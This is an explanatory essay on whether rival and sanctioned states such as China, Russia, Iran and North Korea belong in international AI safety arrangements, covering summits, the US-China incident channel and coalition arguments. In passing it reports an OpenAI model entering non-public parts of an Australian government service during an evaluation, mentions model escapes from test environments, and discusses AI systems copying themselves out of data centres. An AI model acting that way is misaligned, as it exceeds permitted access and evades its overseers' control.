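# Including adversarial and sanctioned states in international AI safety arrangements

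## Which states are meant, and which AI arrangements they belong to

AI safety arrangements are the treaties, political pledges, dialogues, hotlines, scientific bodies and networks through which states try to reduce severe risks from artificial intelligence. Those risks include AI that helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, accidents with military AI, and systems that escape their developers' control. Governments started building these arrangements in earnest in 2023 and have argued about membership ever since. Some want to include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, because harm from a powerful AI system would cross borders regardless of who built it. Others would rather start with states that already trust one another. A third group would deal with distrusted states only on a few subjects.

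### Rivals and sanctions

A rival (or adversarial) state is one that another party to an arrangement treats as a military or strategic opponent. The label depends on who is using it, and the United States and China each see the other as a rival. Iran has firmer grounds than most for using the word, since the United States and Israel went to war with it in February 2026. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) describes the result as a frozen war, with opposing American and Iranian blockades around the Strait of Hormuz.

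A sanctioned state is one under legal restrictions on trade, finance or cooperation. Who must comply with those restrictions depends on who imposed them. UN Security Council sanctions bind every member of the United Nations, but the Council can adopt them only if none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them. Sanctions from one government, or from the European Union, bind the people and companies under its law. The United States extends the reach of its sanctions by threatening foreign banks and firms that do business with its targets.

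| State | Who treats it as a rival | UN Security Council sanctions | Restrictions by particular governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The United States and, to varying degrees, its Asian allies | None | US export controls on advanced chips and trade blacklists of firms; US and EU arms embargoes |
| Russia | Ukraine and the members of NATO | None | Very broad since 2022: the US, the EU, the UK, Japan and others |
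| Iran | The United States and Israel, among others | Back in force since September 2025, though China and Russia deny it | Very broad US sanctions; EU and UK sanctions |
| North Korea | South Korea, Japan and the United States | In force since 2006 | The US, South Korea, Japan, the EU and others |

The second and third columns do not match. Russia invaded a neighbour but is not under UN sanctions, because it would veto them. The United States can also veto sanctions against itself, whatever other governments think of its war with Iran. Governments can even disagree about whether UN sanctions are in force. France, Germany and the United Kingdom restored earlier UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 through a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal, but Russia and China hold that the move had no legal force.

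Rivalry and sanctions also hinder cooperation in different ways. A rival's promises are hard to believe, while sanctions may make it a crime to send the other side a computer or pay for its scientist's flight, even if everyone believes its promises.

### A ban without inspectors, and some terms

All four states already belong to a large security treaty on a dangerous technology, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). It opened for signature in 1972, took effect in 1975, and forbids its members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. It has 189 members, according to the Biological Weapons Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025). The states outside include Israel, which never signed, and Egypt and Syria, which signed but never ratified. The treaty has no inspectors and,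 unlike the ban on chemical weapons, no international organisation to carry it out, only a support unit for which the members approved four staff. A member that suspects cheating can ask the Security Council to investigate, but the suspect may hold a veto there. The Soviet Union violated the treaty on a large scale.

BWC members have a set of confidence-building measures (CBMs), agreed in 1986, instead of inspections. A CBM is a step, usually an exchange of information, that states take to reduce suspicion. The BWC's CBMs are forms, due each year on 15 April, on subjects such as research laboratories, biological defence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants.

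Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment, so filling in a form falls short of it. Verification is intrusive when it needs access to a state's sites, equipment, records or staff, as an on-site inspection does. States can also watch one another from outside, using what arms controllers call national technical means, such as satellites and signals intelligence. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show what is growing in a fermenter or what a data centre is computing. Verification also needs timely detection, which means discovering a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before it gives the violator a decisive advantage.

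A self-enforcing commitment needs little monitoring because each party gains by keeping it, given what the others can see and how they would respond. For example, ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard without anyone monitoring them, because a captain who turned the other way would wreck his own ship too.

The last term, consensus rule, means that a decision fails if any one participating state objects. In 2022, the BWC's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda. The group must adopt its report by consensus, so the treaty's wide membership gives 189 states the power to block it.

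### Who is in the AI arrangements

No AI treaty has this reach. Most AI arrangements are voluntary and only a few years old, and the four states' participation in them varies a lot.

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China, against the public advice of the former prime minister Liz Truss, but not Russia. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the closing declaration, recognising that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China joined the ministers' talks but did not sign their statement. In Paris, in February 2025, China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Russia, Iran and North Korea signed neither the Bletchley text nor the Paris one. The United States and China both endorsed the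 declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, a voluntary text mainly about access to AI and its economic benefits. The two countries have therefore each endorsed texts at three of the four summits. Switzerland is to host the next summit in 2027.

Governments do more of the technical work through an international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The institutes formed the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of the four states was among them. In February 2025 China created its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing Chinese research institutions. The network's members run joint tests on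 real models, so China's absence from it is a bigger obstacle to Chinese and American testers comparing methods than a missing signature on a summit declaration.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI, who serve in a personal capacity, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is formally open to all member states, including Iran and North Korea despite the sanctions on them. Its first two meetings are set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The United States has been the reluctant state, voting against the panel's membership in February 2026 when 117 states voted for it.

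China has also proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as the organization's seat. The plan is slightly at odds with China's support for the UN as the main channel of AI governance. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun stated that position at a September 2026 briefing, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A journalist had asked him whether talks between China and the United States would be enough for the whole world, and he did not say that they would.

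### The September agreement between the United States and China

Those talks are the closest thing to an AI safety arrangement between outright rivals. They had a short history before 2026. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

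Under President Donald Trump, the United States and China resumed discussing AI through their trade talks. China's Ministry of Commerce said the two sides held their first AI dialogue in the United States in September 2026, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two countries had held AI talks before, but not under the trade mechanism. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on China for the administration, used the meetings just before that month's summit to press for a channel for AI incidents.

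Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November 2026, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes both phrases from the White House fact sheet. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but Trump wants it to replace "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the new term, yet the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. Both announcements describe the same arrangements, which are a dialogue, another round in November, and a channel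 for incidents.

China's foreign ministry added a third item, saying the two governments would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw these plans as an attempt to base stability on working-level contacts as well as the two leaders' personal dealings.

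The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but it is less developed so far. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November neither government had made public who would staff it, which incidents would count, or what the side that received an alert should do next. It cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

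A case from June 2026 shows how that could happen. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, as an American ally, could ask for an explanation. If the server had been in China, Chinese officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company's machines and had to guess the intention. An incident channel would be most useful in such a case, but the published terms leave open whether the United States would have to send a warning.

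Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not list these work areas, so the detailed agenda has so far come only from the American side. It is unclear how far Trump himself supports it. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

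### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They disagreed about global AI rules. Trump opposed any worldwide regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But they agreed to draw up an action plan for what both governments now call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, a phrase that recurs in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

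The next day Bessent told CNBC about a further agreement, on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two different ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no major operation should start without a human involved.

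The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target in a trench, or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile faster than any sailor could react. The second would exclude both and apply to something like the opening strike of a war. Bessent returned to the second version when discussing competition between the two countries, so it is probably the safer reading. "Involved" is also loose, since it could mean an officer who weighs the evidence or one who presses a button when prompted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Even the narrow version goes beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. The later discussion of which AI commitments are credible considers whether anyone could tell if a government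 had broken the pledge.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place, as there is no clear sign that officials held a separate session. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no date for one, according to EconoTimes. In September, a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap, carried by The Korea Times, had guessed that "the next exchange" meant the leaders' own meeting. Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and when he came home he spoke about the military pledge. Perhaps the two governments count the leaders' conversation as the November round. If so, the round was held between politicians, and the comparison of testing methods that Bessent had described is still to come. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

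Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and on the same day he, Trump and Xi held the first meeting ever between the leaders of their three countries. It produced nothing on AI. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists the four areas of their joint "Declaration toward Peace": reform of the UN, more refined petroleum, immunity for state officials, and the old formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) reports no AI outcome either. The three did promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Croucher notes that they gave no date, venue or agenda. The meeting still bears on the membership question. Putin is under heavy American sanctions and an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court,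 but neither kept him out of the meeting once Trump and Xi wanted him there, so Russia's absence from the talks on AI is someone's choice.

### What each state can do with AI

How much an absence costs depends on what the absent state could do, and on this measure the four are nowhere near equals.

China is the only one of these states close to the frontier. Its laboratories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and they trail the strongest American systems by some months. China is further behind in chips. In the CNBC interview Bessent put its domestic chip industry "probably many years behind", and said that the most advanced American AI chip it could buy, under licence, was Nvidia's second-tier H200. He was defending his own government's export controls, which it had tightened four days earlier, so he may have exaggerated.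 But a country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in models if it trains them on chips it has bought, rented or stockpiled. A rule about how to train or test the most powerful systems would fail to cover many of them if China stayed outside, and even more if the United States did, since the United States has the strongest models and its companies have had the best-known escapes from test environments.

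Russia is well behind the United States and China in AI. The bank Sber and the internet company Yandex train respectable Russian-language models, but sanctions have cut the country off from most legal supplies of advanced chips, and many of its programmers left after 2022. Russia does matter in military AI. It is testing drones in the war in Ukraine that find their targets with onboard software, and it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. No treaty has limited either of those arsenals since New START, the last US-Russian agreement on strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. A pledge to keep humans in charge of major military decisions is plainly incomplete when only the United States and China have made it.

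Iran and North Korea cannot train anything near the frontier because they lack chips and money, so an arrangement on training frontier models can work without them. They can still use models that others have trained. Iranian state hackers have used American chatbots to research targets and write phishing messages, and North Korean operatives have used them to pass job interviews and hold down remote jobs at Western firms, with the wages going to the regime. Biological and cyber misuse is a different problem, because a downloaded model runs as well in Pyongyang as anywhere else, and only the developers in the United States and China can prevent that by not releasing it. North Korea also has nuclear weapons, so its absence from arrangements on military AI matters, as Russia's does.

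## The case for including rival and sanctioned states

Scientists from China and the West have made the most sustained case for including rivals. Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award in computing. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants called coordinated global action "critical" to preventing unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI development, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, from Russell's Berkeley research centre, CHAI.

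The group has met four more times. In Beijing in March 2024 it proposed "red lines" for AI. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reports two of them: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should act to increase its own power unduly. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting that September, described AI safety as a "global public good". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* records that the scientists wanted an international body to coordinate safety work, and suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. Their proposals therefore did not rely on trusting rivals to behave well.

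These signatures are better evidence of what experts think than of what governments will do, though in China the two groups overlap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, lists Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xue and Zeng have also warned about superhuman AI. A Chinese academic in such a post would probably not sign a text that Beijing objected to.

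### China's stated case

Chinese officials argue for universal AI governance on grounds of safety and fairness. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. He wanted all countries to discuss rules under the United Nations. MIRI also quotes Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the UN in 2023, telling the Security Council that humanity needed the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments".

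The fullest recent version is *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the transcript of Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a "consensus-based global governance framework", with an important role for the UN. He wanted help for developing countries, so that AI would not create a "new historical injustice". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no one, but the United States justifies its chip export controls on national security grounds, so easier access to chips may be part of what China wants in return for cooperating.

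Xi spent far more of the speech on development than on danger. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. His argument also serves China's interests, since a country with fewer chips gains from rules that slow the leader and from technology that others share. The United States is no less self-interested in wanting to keep its lead, and neither country's motive determines whether the argument is right.

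UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a similar argument in Shanghai. According to a UN transcript, he called AI potentially humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and one of its greatest risks, and said that a brighter future depends on partnership. This case covers Iran and North Korea only as part of "all countries", and Xi mentioned neither.

### Harm that crosses borders

The shared-risk argument is that AI accidents and misuse can do damage far from where they begin. A germ designed with a chatbot's help in one country would infect people in others, and a system that copied itself out of a data centre could run on rented servers anywhere. At their London meeting in April 2026, the IDAIS scientists warned that people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's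 *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the scientists asked states to recognise a common threat and coordinate to prevent it.

There is good evidence that American and Chinese experts both see this overlap. NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement calling for practical steps against emerging biological risks. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman discuss cyber and biological misuse as shared concerns, drawing on Edelman's seven years in unofficial talks on AI and national security. In similar official language, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from Xi's Shanghai conference, refers to the potential threat that frontier AI poses to critical infrastructure.

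The argument could also apply to North Korea on biological risks. Its government kept the country's borders shut for more than three years during the Covid-19 pandemic, so it clearly fears imported disease. It has much less to gain from a common rule on cyberattacks, because its hackers steal cryptocurrency to fund the regime. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* covers AI-assisted cyber operations by all four of the states considered here. Other states carry out cyber operations too. Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was very likely American and Israeli work. The London scientists made agreement easier by concentrating on non-state attackers, but a wider pact against cyber misuse would require governments to give up operations they carry out themselves.

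Governments that fear AI may fear different things about it. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that hopes for a global approach to safety depend on the United States and China, but that each regards the other as the problem. An American official may worry about Chinese hackers, while a Chinese official may worry about American dominance.

The organisers of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with computers, skills and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. This weakens the case for treating the scientists' agreement as a sign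 of what states will agree on. But a government that ranks safety second has not dismissed it, and defenders of inclusion can answer that different priorities leave room for a trade, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered access to civilian nuclear technology in return for giving up nuclear weapons.

Governments' interests should differ least on the danger of losing control of an AI system, since none of them would gain from it. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, makes this argument and, TMTPost reports, has proposed an international coalition of safety institutes. The institutes would work on making AI benevolent and keep that research apart from work on making it more intelligent, so that a country could share its safety methods without helping a rival catch up. The argument's weak point is getting governments to contribute. A government that thinks the danger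 remote will do little to avoid it, and one that takes it seriously may still hope that others will contribute instead. The Venice scientists' phrase "public good" implies this problem, since economists use it for benefits that people enjoy whether or not they contributed.

### Restraint while a rival races

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why a state might refuse to limit its AI alone. If its rival does not do the same, the state may fall behind strategically and may not be much safer. Suppose a carelessly built system would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. A country that declined to build it would still be in danger if its rival built it.

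According to Baker and colleagues, this reasoning has already affected domestic law. Technology lobbyists in Washington defeated a push for regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would give China the lead, while the Chinese government retreated from its own stricter proposals amid talk that failing to develop AI was the greatest threat to security. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate an American race for dominance as carrying a high risk of both war and losing control of AI, and they favour an internationally coordinated halt. Those ratings are their own judgement, but by their reasoning a halt that left out China would plainly fail.

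The race argument is mainly about the United States and China. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel on AI put the American share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. China's participation would therefore matter far more to an agreement on training frontier models than universal membership would. Russia is relevant to the argument only because of military AI, and Iran and North Korea are not in the race.

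With five times China's computing power, the United States can slow down by itself for a while. But the best Chinese models trail by only months, so a long American pause would use up the lead. The race argument applies only to restraint that slows development substantially, and many precautions do not. A company that protects its models from theft, or tests them for dangerous biological knowledge, helps its own country whatever China does.

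A more serious difficulty is that China's signature would not remove the fear of being cheated. If both governments would rather see everyone slow down than win the race, each mainly needs reassurance about the other, which talks can partly provide. If either would rather win, it can sign and carry on in secret. Trump's remarks point both ways. He was reluctant in September to add guardrails, but he told NBC News after Shenzhen that he and Xi agreed that even minimal controls would be a good thing, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترامب* (2026). Baker and colleagues think states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, though many of the tools do not exist yet. Until they do, the race argument explains why costly limits without China would be fragile, but gives much less reason to think that limits with China would hold.

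### Models that anyone can download

Any arrangement is weaker if it leaves out a country whose companies openly release AI models. Barnett and Scher expect the open release of highly capable models to drastically increase the danger from terrorists and criminals. They doubt that better defences would make up for this, because biological weapons look easier to build than to defend against. Developers cannot take back a model once they have published it, and a user with the right skills can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

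This argument is mostly about China. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, noted in Shanghai in 2025 that leading Chinese models tended to be open while most American ones were not. He praised open development but wanted guardrails built in during training, according to Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*. If the United States and its allies agreed to stop releasing models above some level of danger, their companies would comply, but users could download a Chinese model instead.

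But China favors open release. Its July 2025 action plan called for a transnational open-source community (Digital Watch, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*), and Xi repeated the theme a year later. Open models attract foreign users to Chinese companies and give other countries an alternative to American services. China might therefore join an arrangement and use its membership to block limits on open release.

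The reply is that China also has hospitals and power stations to protect, and that a rule could exempt most models and cover only those that fail an agreed test for dangerous abilities. The Chinese government already tightly controls what Chinese chatbots may tell their users, so it has no objection in principle to restricting AI. It is unknown whether it would accept a limit that made its companies lose foreign customers. That probably depends on how dangerous the next few generations of Chinese models turn out to be. Including Iran and North Korea would make little difference on this issue, because they use other countries' models.

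### A competing bloc

States that cannot join one set of institutions may build another. The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed, was founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present. Most of the founders are African or Asian countries, but Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela also signed (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *Разумный союз* (Sinyavskaya, 2026), in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, presented WAICO as a Russian-Chinese alliance to counterbalance the West. China prefers to describe it as an answer to the needs of developing countries.

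It is less clear that exclusion caused this, because China pursued its own initiatives even while taking part in the summits. It published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, just before it attended the Bletchley summit, and proposed WAICO five months after signing the Paris declaration, which the United States had refused to sign. Supporters of inclusion can answer that a summit seat did little to offset the chip controls and China's absence from the network of AI safety institutes, and the dates fit that explanation too.

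Countries have not divided neatly between American and Chinese groups. The United States leads Pax Silica, which works on supply chains for chips and minerals and had 24 signatories after its June summit, according to Tanner and colleagues. Kazakhstan joined at that summit and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). China has so far mainly offered developing countries training and technology, which do not conflict with anyone's safety rules.

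A split could do more harm in testing. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative for organisations worldwide to pool their methods of evaluating AI models. The safety institutes' network already does similar work without China. If the two develop different tests, a regulator in London may learn very little from the fact that a model passed in Shanghai.

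Among sanctioned states, this argument applies best to Russia, which has already helped to found an alternative. It may also apply to Iran, because Xi promised to develop AI cooperation centres with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and the BRICS group, and Iran belongs to both.

Including every state also has drawbacks, as the Geneva dialogue showed. The UN convened all 193 member states, a first for a meeting on AI governance. Several participants in a later Brookings discussion were fairly positive, partly because the scientific panel's report had moved the conversation beyond capacity-building to safety. Others found the talks abstract, and Tanner and colleagues note that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more session.

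### Contact before a crisis

The last argument holds even if the parties want different futures. Former American officials say that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Talks also introduce the people who would have to deal with an emergency to each other. Before the September summit, experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management through agreed ways of communicating (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

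Chinese officials would also learn about American weaknesses, which is a reason to choose the agenda carefully. Sharing a method for testing models, for example, reveals less than sharing the results. Talks can also become a substitute for substantive agreement. Xi said in Shenzhen that there is hope for peace "as long as dialogue does not stop", but the declaration he issued with Trump and Putin did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute told Kurtenbach and colleagues that Beijing's priority had been to steer the meeting away from specifics.

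Past hotlines give more reason for doubt, because governments have refused to answer them when tensions were high. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. North Korea stopped answering its hotlines with South Korea two months later. Still, an unanswered call does the caller little harm, and a hotline at least gives governments a way to talk if both are willing.

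This argument applies to all four states, because any of them might blame a rival for an AI accident or be blamed for one. Russia or North Korea would need only a staffed telephone line and would not have to join any organization. Iran and the United States have had no diplomatic relations since 1980, yet Swiss diplomats carried messages between them for decades.

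## The case for building AI safety rules among trusted states first

Many people who accept that AI's dangers cross borders still want to write the first rules without China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. One is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except on biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks. Otherwise he wants democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, above all China, and to arm themselves with AI within limits. Anthropic accordingly asks for strict export controls on advanced chips and thinks elected governments should shape the rules for AI. The company competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain from those controls, but its argument still needs an answer.

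Officials in Washington put more weight on leading in AI. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that the United States had to win on innovation, market share and supply chains. In Transport Topics' *US Seeks New Alliances to Bolster AI Supply Chains*, he calls AI a two-horse race, though he also wants a stable relationship with China.

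Trump's opposition to worldwide AI rules differs from the case for starting with trusted states because he objects to the rules themselves. If inspectors could prove that China was keeping its promises, people who want to start with trusted states would have much less reason to leave China out, but Trump would still object. According to EconoTimes, he did acknowledge in Shenzhen that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

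The two views overlap in practice, since Helberg works for Trump. In June 2026 he presented a declaration that 35 countries signed, and said governments should not see AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The same month, Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei and Helberg could therefore belong to the same coalition yet disagree about whether it should have any safety rules.

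### The San Francisco Declaration

The American-led supply-chain group Pax Silica is the most active coalition of this sort. On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi, the United States signed the group's San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, Times of Oman, 2026, citing a State Department release). Accounts that mention only eight partners probably rely on a Financial Times report. *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* (Park, 2026) relays that report without Singapore in the list, and adds that Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign the following week.

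The signatories promised to protect sensitive technologies, including software, know-how and manufacturing capacity, from theft or acquisition by hostile actors. They also promised to protect the ports, energy networks and communications systems that AI supply chains depend on. They plan five working groups on pro-innovation policy, the adoption of AI in industry, supply-chain cooperation, secure logistics hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

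This is only loosely an AI safety agreement. Better protection against theft helps safety, because a thief could remove a stolen model's safeguards, but the announced terms don't require companies to test their models or hold back dangerous ones. The coalition could take up safety later. The governments signed less than a year after Pax Silica was founded, which shows that they can organise quickly without their rivals.

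Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from China's state media, calls the group an "exclusive small circle" that will raise costs and slow innovation, and argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance for all of humanity. That is a fair objection to rules that a small group would impose on everyone, but it has less force against ten governments agreeing to guard their own factories and ports.

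### Cheating on a rule that others keep

The most important argument for leaving rivals out is that a cheater gains most when everyone else complies. Suppose China's best models trail American ones by six months, and both governments agree to stop training larger models for a year. If China secretly continues at half its normal speed, it makes six months of progress and catches up. If the United States had kept training at full speed, the same half-speed programme would have left China a year behind. If the United States cheated in this way while China complied, it would double its lead to a year.

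The risk of cheating is a good reason to distrust an unverified pause, but a weaker reason to form a coalition of trusted states. If those states paused without China, China could carry on openly at full speed, without breaking any promise, and finish six months ahead. The members would be worse off than if China had joined and cheated.

Excluding rivals does prevent false confidence. Governments that trust a rival's signature may relax their chip controls, cut their intelligence work and stop preparing for a breach. This fear is reasonable, because the Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. A government with no promise from China has no such reason to relax these precautions, although a sensible government could also sign an agreement and keep monitoring China.

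Coalition advocates want to use chip controls to slow down outsiders who might race ahead. The controls are meant to lengthen the democracies' lead, so that they can use some of that time to work on safety. This only works if the leading country does so, and Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that the present American government would not. The physicist Max Tegmark has a more basic objection to this strategy, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation call "entente". He thinks that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI, so the winner of the race would lose control of it along with everyone else.

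Barnett and Scher examine the extreme version of the strategy, a national project in which the United States races for control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse as low because a single project could keep its models away from terrorists. But the project would also have to avoid a war, keep its AI under control, turn a technical lead into a decisive one and prevent a power grab at home. Failure at any of these could be catastrophic, so the project is a poor bet even for someone who trusts the United States completely.

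The argument about cheating, like the one about racing, applies mainly to rules that slow development, because a state gains little by secretly skipping a safety test.

### Courts, newspapers and staff

Anthropic argues for democracies on the grounds that governments accountable to their people face checks on how they use powerful technology. An official in Washington or London who breaks an AI agreement has to worry about judges, reporters and whistleblowers, while an official in Beijing or Pyongyang has much less to fear from them. If so, an unverified promise constrains democracies more than authoritarian states, and democracies give up more by signing the same text.

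There is some good evidence for starting with trusted states. The United States missed its 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons and finished only in 2023, but it did so in full view of inspectors and its own press. In 2017 Russia declared that it had destroyed its stockpile, but British investigators concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury the next year. In AI, OpenAI itself disclosed that one of its models had entered an Australian government service, which is how the world knows about it.

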